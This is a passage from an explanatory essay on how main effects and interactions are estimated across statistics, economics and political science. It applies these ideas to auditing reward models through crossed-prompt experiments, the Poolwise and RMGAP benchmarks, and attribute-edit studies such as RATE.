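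(3 × 6 − 1.5 × 6) / 4.5 = 2

A Type III analysis keeps the interaction in the model and gives the rows equal weight, so the main effect is 0. The main effect's sum of squares is 2² × 4.5 = 18 under Type II and 0 under Type III. If the scores within each cell have a variance of 4, the Type II test shows a preference for refusing that is significant at the 5% level, and the Type III test shows none. The interaction has a sum of squares of 144 under both methods.

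The Type II estimate is the main effect from the hierarchical split of the functional ANOVA, weighted by the data, and it has the same weakness. With 6 refusals and 2 answers on harmful prompts, and 4 refusals and 12 answers on benign ones, it would be −2. *Testable Hypotheses for Unbalanced Neuroimaging Data* explains that people use it anyway because a main effect is worth testing only when there is no interaction, so the test may as well assume there is none. By this reasoning, an analyst who finds an interaction should ignore the main effects. The paper cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who called interpreting them then "an exercise in fatuity".

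Type III estimates don't depend on the counts, but weighting the categories equally is also a choice. If the auditor divided the benign prompts into three categories with the same scores, harmful prompts would be one row in four and the main effect would become −3. Venables similarly complains that Type III replaces a hypothesis that depends on the design with an equally arbitrary one.

*Yates's MWSM SS* (2017) notes that when the software company SAS introduced Type III, a 1976 paper by Goodnight asserted, without giving a justification, that the results match Frank Yates's weighted squares of means if no cell is empty. Type III became standard partly through software. According to Venables, the makers of the statistics package S-PLUS added it over the objections of the statisticians they consulted, because the US Food and Drug Administration required it. Opinions on its usefulness differ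 sharply. TIBCO's *Sums of Squares*, a software manual, estimates that Type III is the test researchers want in probably 99% of applications, whereas Venables considers the occasions for testing a main effect beside its interaction "extremely rare and special".

The choice may matter little when the data are only mildly unbalanced. Venables reanalyses an experiment in which rats of four genotypes raised litters of the same four genotypes. The sum of squares for the litter's genotype is 60 or 64, depending on whether it enters the model before or after the mother's, and 28 under Type III. The sum of squares for the mother's genotype ranges from 672 to 775, so every version leads to the conclusion that the mother's genotype matters and the litter's doesn't.

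### Main effects and marginal effects

Psychologists had already debated these methods under other names. In 1975 Overall, Spiegel and Cohen recommended what is now called Type III, on the principle that an analysis of data with unequal counts should estimate the same quantities as a balanced experiment with the same factors.

Cramer and Appelbaum (1980), in *Nonorthogonal Analysis of Variance*, accept the principle but deny that it is a reason to prefer Type III. The models an analyst compares don't include the counts, so in their view every method satisfies the principle once those models are specified. They also fault the demonstration by Overall and colleagues, who duplicated observations to make the counts equal and so violated the assumption of independent observations. Their first point is convincing only when the additive model is true. In the 24-response example it is false, and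 the Type II estimate changes from 2 to −2 when the counts change.

Their practical argument is that, when there is no interaction, an additive model estimates each cell mean more precisely because it uses data from the whole table. In a two-by-five experiment, it reduced the variance of the estimated mean in a cell with three observations from 0.33 to about 0.15. They therefore recommend testing the interaction first. If it is significant, the analyst should not test main effects, though comparing particular cells may help. If it isn't, the analyst should drop the interaction and use the additive model.

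Cramer and Appelbaum also separate two ideas that share a name. They define a main effect as the common effect of a treatment whatever else accompanies it, and a marginal effect as an average over its occurrences. The two are the same only in an additive table. They give a table with cell means of 10 and 20 in one row and 20 and 10 in the other. The difference between the rows is 0 if the columns have equal weight, and −10 or 10 if one column has all the weight. With 10 and 20 in one row and 30 and 40 in the other, the difference is 20 under any weights. In these terms, the b(y) of a reward model is a marginal effect unless every c(x,y) is zero.

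Cramer and Appelbaum concede that Type III is a valid test of equally weighted averages, and that such marginal effects are sometimes of interest. But they want the substantive problem to determine the weights, and they see no general reason for equal ones.

### Arbitrary factors and exact zeros

Much of this dispute is about whether a main effect is exactly zero. Gelman (2023), in *When your regression model has interactions*, writes that this question has never been of interest in decades of practice, and that textbooks have turned an estimation problem into a hypothesis-testing problem. This seems right for an audit. Nobody expects the average effect of refusal to be exactly zero, so a developer would learn very little from a p-value against that hypothesis. The size of the effect and how it varies are more useful.

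Gelman usually keeps main effects in a model that has their interaction, but would call the rule a "hierarchical heuristic" rather than a principle. There are good reasons to break it. For example, if an experimenter assigns a treatment just after time 0, the treatment can't have affected the outcome at time 0, so the natural model lets the treatment change the slope over time but includes no main effect of treatment.

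In *The marginality principle revisited*, Morris, van Smeden and Pham (2023) object on more basic grounds that which terms count as lower-order depends on what people chose to measure. Heart rate in beats per minute is a ratio of two measurements, so the principle would have analysts also include the number of beats and the counting time. But the person taking the pulse chooses the counting time, which has nothing to do with the patient. If a device recorded heart rate and time directly, the number of beats would be the product of two measured variables, so it would look like the interaction instead.

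They revive a challenge that the statistician Dennis Lindley put to Nelder in 1977. It starts with a two-by-two table that has yields of 3 and 5 in each row, so the only effect is the main effect of the column factor. A new factor, which records whether the original two were at the same level, then replaces the column factor, while the row factor stays. The yields become 3 and 5 in one row and 5 and 3 in the other, which is an interaction without main effects. Nelder answered that this was like rotating the axes in multivariate analysis, well defined mathematically but perhaps without practical sense.

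The refusal table shows that the rotated version can be the more sensible one. Keep the prompt as a factor, but replace "refuse or comply" with "suitable or unsuitable", where refusing is suitable for harmful prompts and complying for benign ones:

| | Suitable response | Unsuitable response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Benign prompt | +4 | −2 | 6 |

The same four scores now have a main effect of 6 points and no interaction. Suitability is probably closer to what the developers wanted to reward than refusal is. It is also harder to code, because an auditor has to read the prompt to judge it, whereas a keyword search can find most refusals.

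Another of Morris and colleagues' examples is a new operation that only a trained surgeon can perform. Nobody needs to know the effect of the operation without the training, so a factorial trial that separates the two is unnecessary, though a critic might demand one. Morris and colleagues conclude that the choice of terms needs an argument from the subject matter. They still regard one critic's use of marginality against Type III tests in trials with several centres as sensible.

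### The cost of ignoring interactions in field experiments

Development economists often test two treatments at once by assigning people to neither, either or both. With T₁ and T₂ equal to 1 for people who receive a treatment and 0 otherwise, the full regression, or long model, is

Y = a + b₁T₁ + b₂T₂ + b₃T₁T₂ + error

The short model leaves out the interaction term, b₃T₁T₂. If half the participants receive T₂, the short model's coefficient on T₁ estimates b₁ + b₃/2, the average of the effect of T₁ alone and its effect alongside T₂. Suppose a cash grant has no effect on income by itself but raises it by 4 when people also receive training. The short model's estimate is then 2, but the effect would be 0 for a government that plans to hand out grants without training.

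Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined the 27 factorial experiments that the top five economics journals published between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen used the short model, which omits the interactions. When Muralidharan and colleagues added the interactions, more than half of the results lost significance.

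This doesn't mean that more than half of the results were false, because the long model's estimates are less precise. In a balanced experiment with N participants and an error variance of σ², the short model compares one half of the sample with the other, so its estimate has a variance of 4σ²/N. The long model's b₁ compares two quarters of the sample and has a variance of 8σ²/N. Its standard error is therefore 41% larger even if the treatments don't interact. An estimate 2.5 standard errors from zero in the short model would be only 1.8 away in the long model, and would lose significance even if its value stayed the same. The reanalysis does establish that many published conclusions relied on an unverified assumption.

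Testing that assumption first, as Cramer and Appelbaum advised, is risky. The estimate of b₃ has a variance of 16σ²/N, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many participants as detecting a short-model effect of the same size. Many experiments will therefore miss an interaction that is large enough to bias the short model. With even modest interactions, using the short model whenever the interaction is insignificant produces false positives 12% to 36% of the time instead of 5%, a problem that World Bank economist Berk Özler discusses in Development Impact's *(What) Should you do (with) experiments with factorial designs?*. Cramer and Appelbaum thought a large interaction was unlikely to go undetected in a reasonable sample, but the trouble in field experiments comes mostly from smaller interactions that are hard to detect and still too large to ignore.

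Özler agrees with most of the criticism. One remedy is to leave out the group that receives both treatments, and assign about 42% of participants to the control group and 29% to each treatment. But Özler defends averaging over the other treatment in some cases. In an experiment on contraceptive counselling, researchers varied both the counselling strategy and the price discount. Nobody yet knew the best price, so the effect of counselling averaged over all the discounts was at least as useful as its effect at the current price. Centring the price variable in the long model gives that average, and the same regression also estimates how the effect changes with price.

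Economists face this trade-off because participants are expensive. An auditor who can run a reward model has far less excuse for leaving interactions out, because scoring another thousand inputs costs little and the same input normally gets the same score each time.

### The average marginal component effect

The closest parallel to the debate about reward models is in political science. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles, such as candidates for office, whose attributes the researcher randomizes. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) proposed summarizing the choices with the average marginal component effect (AMCE) in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. The AMCE is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one of its attributes changes, averaged over the profile's other attributes, all of its opponent's attributes, and the respondents.

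Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, prove that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, reproduces their example, in which five voters rank four candidates:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters | Republican man | Republican woman | Democratic man | Democratic woman |
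| Two voters | Democratic woman | Republican woman | Democratic man | Republican man |

In either party, three of the five voters prefer the man to the woman. Men also win three of the four contests between a man and a woman. But over all six possible contests, men receive 14 votes and women 16. The AMCE of being male is 14/30 − 16/30 = −1/15, or about −7 percentage points.

The result comes from how strongly the voters care about gender. The three who prefer men put party first, so changing a candidate from a woman to a man moves the candidate up one place. The other two put gender first, so the same change moves the candidate down two places. The total is 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1. Adding a gender effect to a party effect can reproduce either ranking, so no individual voter needs an interaction between gender and party, and the interaction is instead between gender and the voter.

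Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, accept the mathematics but defend the average. They reply that the AMCE is an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, whatever the structure of voters' preferences, and that most empirical research on elections is about vote shares. They see the AMCE's sensitivity to the strength of preferences as an advantage. For example, nearly all right-handed voters might prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal, but hardly any would vote on that basis. The share of voters who prefer right-handed candidates would be large and the AMCE close to zero, and they argue that the AMCE would be the better guide to an election.

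Splitting the example by type of contest shows what each side has right. Every candidate has one possible opponent from the same party and two from the other party. Against the same-party opponent, the man gets 60% of the vote and the woman 40%. Against the other party, a Republican man averages 60% and a Republican woman 80%, while a Democratic man averages 20% and a Democratic woman 40%. Being male adds 20 points in one contest out of three and subtracts 20 points in the other two, for an average effect of −1/15, or about −6.7 points. A party strategist who wants votes in the general election should prefer a woman, but a man has the advantage over a woman in either party's primary. Anyone who cares only about which party wins can ignore gender, because the Republican wins all four contests between the parties.

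The mixture of contests therefore matters as much as the voters. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai point out that most conjoint experiments draw every combination of attributes with equal probability, although real candidates are distributed very differently. They show that estimates can change substantially under a realistic distribution, and propose either drawing profiles from the distribution of interest or using a model to reweight the results of completed experiments. Imai notes that without interactions, the AMCE would be the same under every distribution and the two camps would have nothing to disagree about. All sides agree on what the AMCE is, so the remaining question is which quantity suits a given application.

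Reward models inherit this problem because developers train them on the pooled choices of many people. Suppose a developer trains a Bradley-Terry model on all six contests in equal numbers, fitting a separate score for each candidate. The best fit ranks the candidates by total votes and gives the woman a score 0.22 higher than the man in both parties. It predicts that 55% of voters prefer the woman to a man of the same party, when only 40% do. An auditor would find a main effect in favour of women and no interaction between gender and party. Both findings would describe the reward model correctly, but most of the people who supplied the data have the opposite preference.

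### Matching the average to a decision

A main effect is informative when someone has to make one choice for all the contexts in the average and the weights match how often those contexts will occur. The party strategist is in that position if the nominee will face a known mix of opponents. So is a developer who has to pick a single fallback message for every prompt that arrives while a system is overloaded. If the reward model is a good guide, the developer should compare a refusal with other fixed messages by their average scores over those prompts.

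A language model in training, by contrast, can respond differently to each prompt, so the average effect is most misleading when the effect changes sign between prompts. In the refusal table with 90% benign prompts, refusing has a main effect of −4.8 relative to complying. A policy of always complying follows that average, but it scores 6 points below the better response on every harmful prompt, an average loss of 0.6 points per prompt overall. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the main effect is 0, even though always complying and always refusing each lose an average of 3 points per prompt.

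Now suppose refusing lowers the score by 6 points on benign prompts and by 1 point on harmful ones. There is still an interaction, but complying scores higher on both kinds of prompt, so always complying gives the highest score. With 90% benign prompts, the main effect of refusing is −5.5, which has the right sign for both kinds of prompt but the wrong size. Under the training rule used earlier, with τ = 2 and an initial refusal rate of 50%, refusals would fall to 5% on benign prompts but only to 38% on harmful ones.

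## Experiments that score the same responses under different prompts

A crossed design scores the same set of responses under each of several prompts. An auditor with access to the reward model can fill in every cell of the resulting table.

What the table separates depends on which cells the auditor compares. For one response y under two prompts x and x′,

r(x,y) − r(x′,y) = [a(x) − a(x′)] + [c(x,y) − c(x′,y)]

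When a single response's score falls under a different prompt, the fall combines a difference in prompt offsets with a difference in interactions. If the auditor draws replacement prompts at random from the same set as the originals, the offsets cancel on average, because every prompt serves equally often as an original and as a replacement. With two responses, the auditor can compare the reward gap between them under x and under x′. Any change in that gap is due to interaction, as it is for human comparisons.

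Researchers have measured all of these quantities, and two of the results seem to contradict each other.

### Replacing the prompt

Mao and colleagues used the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B to compute the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses in two preference datasets. They then recomputed the gaps after replacing each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred near their original values. A good answer about South African politics would keep most of its lead over a bad one even if the question were about cooking. Mao and colleagues conclude that the gap depends mainly on the responses, and that such a model can prefer the wrong response when a familiar response appears under a new prompt.

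The result covers one model, and both datasets were part of its training data. Having learned to score one text above another, the model may keep doing so under any prompt, so the test may overstate how additive it is on text it has not seen. Individual prompts can also raise or lower a gap considerably while the average gap stays the same.

### Eight ways to change the input

*Poolwise* covers more models and more kinds of replacement. Its core set is six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. It also runs some of the same tests on twelve other scorers, including general language models that rate answers. The main dataset is the HelpSteer2 validation set, which has 519 prompts with two rated responses each.

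Each response was scored with its original prompt, four random prompts, four random prompts of similar length, the four most similar prompts in the set, three prompts that asked for something related, three paraphrases of the original, and one fixed instruction such as "Please respond." An eighth condition kept the original prompt but replaced the response with a polite stock reply. The table gives the average drop in score, in standard deviations of the original scores, except for paraphrases, where it gives the average absolute change in the same units.

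| Model | Random prompt | Most similar prompts | Related task | Paraphrase | Own prompt beats four random ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 0.18 | 99 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.60 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 0.23 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 88 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.17 | 99 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.20 | 99 |
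| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 0.12 | 94 |

By chance, a response would score higher under its own prompt than under all four random ones 20% of the time. These models' scores clearly depend on the prompt, and the size of the drop depends on how badly the prompt and response are mismatched. On a subset of the prompts, asking only part of the original question, or asking it as part of a larger one, lowered the score by 0.67 to 1.29 standard deviations. Moving the question to a different domain lowered it by 1.2 to more than 3.

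A language model wrote the related-task prompts, so they might have lower offsets than real prompts. Scoring the same stock reply under every prompt tests this. For most models, the original prompt scored higher than all three related versions about 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance, so their related-task penalty depends on the response. For DPA-Mistral-7B and the older Skywork model, the original won 43% and 47% of the time, so some of their penalty comes from the prompt alone.

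*Poolwise* then fitted the scores with a term for the response, a term for the prompt and a term for whether the two belong together. The match term was the largest, at 4 to 18 times the response effect. Swapping one wrong prompt for another changed a score about as much as swapping the response. The paper doesn't break this range down by model or say whether it compares variances or standard deviations. If it compares variances, the typical effect of a match is only about two to four times that of the response. A ratio of variances would also depend on how many mismatched pairs went into the fit, as in any crossed table. Even so, an audit that reported only b(y) would omit the largest of the three effects.

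Reward models read their input in a chat template, and most templates close the response with a marker. Leaving out this marker can make a model seem almost insensitive to the prompt. When *Poolwise* omitted it, the random-prompt penalty fell from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM and from 3.16 to 0.51 for the newer Skywork model. This is probably because such models compute the score from the network's state at the last token, which was the marker during training.

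### Scores that cluster by prompt

*Poolwise* also uses these data to gauge the prompt offset roughly, by estimating the share of score variance that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. For the six core models on HelpSteer2, the share ranges from 0.34 to 0.64. For human ratings of the same responses it is −0.01, which is effectively zero because this estimator can be slightly negative. People's average rating was about the same for every prompt, while the reward models scored the responses to some prompts much higher than the responses to others.

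In natural data, the share reflects more than the size of a(x), because a prompt's average score also includes the main effects of the responses it happened to get. When a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." replaces every prompt, only the responses vary, but the scores still cluster by original prompt, with shares of 0.44 to 0.59. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other in topic, style and length. For the Tulu model, the average scores of each prompt's responses under the real prompt and under the fixed instruction had a correlation of 0.81, so most of the clustering comes from the responses. For the older Skywork model, the correlation was 0.13.

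An auditor also cannot determine the offset by scoring one standard reply under every prompt. The correlation between that reply's score and the average score of the real responses ranged from −0.30 for DPA-Mistral-7B to 0.40 for Tulu. The offset is an average over responses, so it depends on which responses are included.

Comparisons do not constrain offsets, so offsets should vary between training runs. *Poolwise* found this variation when it trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model five times on HelpSteer2 comparisons, changing only the random seed. The between-prompt share, measured on the older HelpSteer data, ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. Across five runs trained on ratings of the same responses, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.48.

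### Why the gap can stay still while the scores collapse

The six models lose up to 3.65 standard deviations when the prompt is wrong, and yet the gaps that Mao and colleagues measured hardly moved. Both can be true of the same model. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are a good and a mediocre answer to prompt x₁, z₁ and z₂ are a good and a mediocre answer to prompt x₂, and a wrong prompt costs any answer 9 points:

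| | y₁ | y₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt x₁ | 5 | 3 | −4 | −6 |
| Prompt x₂ | −4 | −6 | 5 | 3 |

Every interaction term is +4.5 or −4.5, and the interaction makes up 95% of the variance. But y₁ scores 2 points higher than y₂ under either prompt, because the penalty applies equally to both answers and cancels from the gap. The replacement test would therefore find no dependence on the prompt. *Poolwise* also notes that tests based on reward gaps detect a mismatch that affects one response more than the other, but cancel any effect the two share.

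Whether the 9-point fall counts as a prompt offset or an interaction also depends on which responses are in the table. Without z₁ and z₂, the remaining four scores are perfectly additive, so the whole fall counts as prompt offset. It counts as an interaction only when the table includes answers that suit x₂.

This arithmetic shows that the findings are compatible, but not that gaps persist when the prompt changes. Further measurements in *Poolwise* suggest that they often don't. On the HelpSteer data, a response that people rated one standard deviation above the others for its prompt scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher under its own prompt, depending on the model. Under random prompts, the advantage ranged from −0.22 to +0.26, and three of the six models tended to score the better response lower. One plausible reason is that a helpful answer is more specific to its question, and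 so fits a different question less well. On HelpSteer2, the advantage was 0.27 to 0.53 under the right prompt and 0.06 to 0.23 under random prompts.

Tulu comes closest to the pattern that Mao and colleagues describe, keeping 0.23 of its 0.30 advantage on HelpSteer2. The older Skywork model kept 0.06 of 0.46. So the cancellation explains part of the apparent conflict, and the rest probably comes from testing different models on different data, since only one side used training pairs.

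### Information in the prompt offset

Subtracting the offset does not affect a choice among answers to one prompt. But developers also use reward models to filter training data by keeping the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts, and there the offset affects which responses they keep.

*Poolwise* tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four responses rated from 0 to 4. Each of six models selected the 30% of responses it scored highest, or 454 responses. The average rating of the selected responses ranged from 3.20 to 3.33 across the models, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. *Poolwise* then estimated each prompt's offset as the average score of twelve new responses written by two small language models, and subtracted it from the scores of the original responses. Selecting by the adjusted scores lowered the average rating for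 all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

The newer Skywork model lost the most. Subtraction replaced half of its selection, and the responses that came in had an average rating of 2.65, while those that dropped out had 3.31. The product of the share replaced and the difference in rating is the loss:

0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33

That eliminated about three quarters of the model's advantage over a random choice. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the subtraction removed the part of the raw scores that reflected this. The loss appeared whether the models kept 10% of the responses or 70%. On a set of instructions where a program can check compliance, the pass rate of the selected responses fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries the effect was smaller, and one model did not get worse.

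Oddly, the two largest losses were in models trained on comparisons, which never received a direct signal about the level of a prompt. The features that separate good from bad answers within a prompt may also separate prompts with good answers from prompts with bad ones. Separating prompts this way does depend on reading the real prompt. Across prompts, the correlation between average scores and average human ratings was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompt, and it dropped to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

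Training directly on each prompt's average rating works better. *Poolwise* trained matched versions of small models on HelpSteer ratings. One version learned these averages, and another learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with the averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher from 1,123 held-out prompts, but it ordered pairs slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%).

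The benefit depends on what counts as quality. HelpSteer ratings differ between prompts, so there were differences between prompts to detect. On HelpSteer2, where ratings don't differ between prompts, subtracting the score of the other response to the same prompt slightly raised the correlation with the ratings for four of the six models. There is also no evidence yet that the better selection makes a better chatbot. Language models trained on selections made with and without the offsets both won 50% to 51% of comparisons against the model they started from.

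### What mismatched prompts cannot show

Pairing an answer with a random question mostly tests whether the reward model penalizes irrelevant answers. It reveals very little about interactions like those in the refusal table, where both responses are coherent under both prompts and what matters is which one scores higher. Two reward models could penalize irrelevance equally and still score refusal above compliance on completely different prompts.

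A small penalty is also ambiguous. A stock refusal fits almost any prompt, so a reward model may correctly give it nearly the same score under a new one. The auditor has to know how well the response suits the new prompt before interpreting the change in score.

Training on human comparisons also does little to constrain the scores of mismatched pairs, and the effect of the missing end marker shows that the penalty for a mismatch can be fragile. *Poolwise* cautions that even a fixed instruction may take the input outside the range the model was trained on. The penalty also has no human benchmark, because nobody collects human ratings of answers to random questions. People would surely agree that an irrelevant answer is bad, but not on whether it should lower the score by one standard deviation or three.

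A better experiment uses several prompts under which all the responses make sense and only the right choice among them changes.

### Prompts that reverse the right answer

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset by writing pairs of contexts for the same two responses, so that the better response in one context was the worse one in the other. Existing preference models did better when given the context but did not fully account for it.

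*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) extends the idea to four responses and four prompts. Each of its 1,097 test items starts from an ordinary request. Language models answer it in four styles, which differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model takes all four answers and writes a new prompt for each, designed to make that answer the only right choice. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Every prompt also comes in two paraphrases. For mathematics and code, programs check that the answers are correct, so they should differ in style but not in accuracy.

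The design gives an exact baseline for a reward model without interactions. For two responses, y₁ and y₂, that suit prompts x₁ and x₂ respectively, an additive scorer has the same gap, b(y₁) − b(y₂), under both prompts. A nonzero gap therefore ranks the two responses correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under the other. Each item's twelve comparisons of a right response with a wrong one form six such pairs, so the scorer gets exactly 50%. When it has to pick the best of four responses, it picks the one with the highest b under every prompt, which is right for one prompt in four, or 25%. Ties can only lower these figures, since the benchmark counts them as errors.

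A scorer that orders the responses at random would also average 50% and 25%, but it can be distinguished from an additive scorer by comparing rankings across paraphrases. An additive scorer ranks the four responses identically under all three phrasings of a prompt, while three random rankings would all match with a probability of 1 in 576.

| Scorer | Pairs right (%) | Best of four right (%) | Same ranking under all three phrasings (%) |
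|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, no ties | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Random | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating one at a time | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |
| Two DPO models | 54–55 | 30–31 | 56–59 |

Among 24 scorers, the highest accuracy is 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on best-of-four choices, reached by different models. A scorer with that best-of-four accuracy picks the right response for about two of the four prompts, while an additive scorer picks it for one.

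The accuracy on pairs also puts a floor under the amount of interaction. Let P be the share of mirrored pairs in which a scorer is right under both prompts. It can be right at most half the time on the others, so

accuracy ≤ P + (1 − P)/2, which gives P ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

For the Skywork model, P is at least 40%, meaning that its preference reverses in the right direction when the prompt is reversed in at least 40% of mirrored pairs. No reward that is additive, on any scale, can produce these reversals. The model could still prefer the same response under both prompts in up to 60% of pairs.

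The DPO models are language models that developers trained directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. An auditor can derive a score from how much training raised the probability of each response. For these two, P is guaranteed to be only 9% to 11%. Noise does not explain these low values, because the models' rankings are among the most stable under paraphrase. Both models behave much more like an additive scorer, with style preferences that change only a little with the prompt. Tulu, the model with the smallest mismatch penalty in *Poolwise*, gets 62.68% of pairs right, the lowest of the five conventional reward models for which Zhou and Li give detailed results. A DPO model from the same family gets 55.38%.

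Accuracy near the baseline needs more careful interpretation when a language model rates answers one at a time, because it often gives several answers the same mark. Qwen2.5-7B gets only 43.77% of pairs right, which is worse than an additive scorer could do without ties. Ties may also explain DeepSeek-V3.2's 52.51%, so that result isn't good evidence of additivity.

The newer Skywork model scores a response highest under its own prompt 99% of the time when the alternatives are four random prompts, but it picks the best of four on-topic responses to a prompt only 49% of the time. Recognising that an answer belongs to a question is far easier than telling which answer the person wanted. Ordinary benchmarks can miss this difference because each pair of responses normally appears under only one prompt. The same model scored between 84% and 98% on the four sections of RewardBench in the *Poolwise*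 tests.

Zhou and Li deliberately removed differences in overall quality, so their benchmark can't show how much of a reward model's everyday behaviour is additive. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and decided which response each prompt calls for. Two other models reviewed the items, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. Some of the reward models' apparent errors may therefore be choices a person would agree with.

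### Every word in the vocabulary

Christian and colleagues ran a crossed design with very few prompts and a very large number of responses. They scored the whole vocabulary as answers to three questions, which asked about the "greatest", "best" and "worst" thing ever. One-word answers avoid much of the trouble with mismatched prompts, because any noun is a possible answer to all three questions.

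Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated in all ten models. Comparing "best" with "worst" is more informative. With two equally weighted prompts, the average of a word's two scores gives its main effect, apart from a constant, and half the difference gives its interaction. If the average score is −2 under both prompts, a word that scores 2 as the best thing and −6 as the worst has a main effect of 0 and interactions of +4 and −4. A word that scores 1 under both has a main effect of 3 and no interaction.

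Christian and colleagues found that token scores under the "best" and "worst" prompts form a funnel shape. Many tokens score badly under both prompts, some score well under one and badly under the other, and a few score well under both. If the reward models treated "worst" as the exact opposite of "best", all the variation would lie in the difference between the two scores. The tokens that score well under both include "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recent coinage for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. It makes sense that "depends" has a high main effect, since it is an acceptable way to avoid answering either question.

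The effect of word frequency on scores also seems to depend on the question. Common words scored significantly higher in all ten models when the question was about the best thing and in seven when it was about the worst, which looks like another main effect. But after the experimenters controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect was significant in two models for "best" and eight for "worst".

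The distinction between main effects and interactions matters most for the study's most troubling result. Terms for some minority groups were among the lowest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suggest that the training data contained these words mostly in responses that people had rejected, which implies a main effect, a penalty on the words under any prompt. But the low scores could also come from an interaction, if the model places the groups at the bad end of a scale from best to worst. The words would then score high as answers to the question about the worst thing ever, so one more score per word, under that prompt, would distinguish the two explanations. In a chatbot trained with the reward model, the main effect would teach it to avoid mentioning the groups at all, while the interaction would teach it to disparage them when asked.

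## Experiments that edit one attribute of a response

Edit studies change one attribute of a response, such as its length, tone or format, while crossed designs change the prompt. An auditor asks a language model to rewrite each response in a collection so that only that attribute differs, scores both versions against the same prompt, and averages the change in reward.

### The average treatment effect as a main effect

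Let y(1) and y(0) be two versions of a response, with and without the attribute. The average treatment effect (ATE) is

ATE = average of [r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

The scores from such an experiment form a table with one row per case and two columns, one for each version. A case is a prompt plus everything about the response that the edit leaves unchanged. The ATE is the difference between the two column means, so it is the attribute's main effect over the cases in the table. If the edit changes the score by δ in one row, that row's interaction is (δ − ATE)/2 in the first column and the negative of that in the second.

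Each δ is a reward gap that combines a difference in b with a difference in c, so this main effect is not simply a difference in b(y). A crossed design would average the difference in c to zero over all prompts, but an edit study leaves each response under its own prompt, so that difference remains. Leaving responses under their own prompts means the auditor never has to score an answer to the wrong question, but the ATE then holds only for the chosen cases.

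### Why RATE rewrites twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) starts with the simplest alternative, comparing the average score of responses that have an attribute with that of responses that don't. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, this comparison counts the penalty for typos as a penalty for negativity. Rewriting each review avoids that problem, but the language model used for the rewriting (GPT-4o) also makes other, unrequested changes.

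Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite a response twice, first to reverse the attribute and then to restore it. The auditor compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Because both texts have been through GPT-4o, any changes it makes to every text cancel out.

To test this, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should not affect the score. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with a consonant and scored higher, at −5.6, because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Comparing the original with this rewrite would therefore make starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. The second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of 0. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near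 zero as the number of typos grew, while the other two estimates became increasingly biased.

The correction also matters for real attributes. The paper prints scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of simple explanations, after edits to their length. The reward model is ArmoRM, whose scores for these texts range from about 0.08 to 0.17. From those scores one can work out both estimates:

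| Texts compared | Average effect of a longer answer | Longer version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Original and first rewrite | +0.019 | 8 of 8 |
| First and second rewrite | +0.002 | 5 of 8 |

Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length, but the full experiments give similar results. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. Developers who subtract a length penalty in training may therefore be correcting for a smaller bias than they think.

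The individual effects in the second row range from −0.009 to +0.010, so several are about four or five times the size of the average, some positive and some negative. Part of that spread is noise from the rewriting, which an auditor could measure by rewriting each answer several times. The main results are averages for each reward model, attribute and dataset, so the only differences between contexts they show are differences between datasets.

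### What the double rewrite assumes

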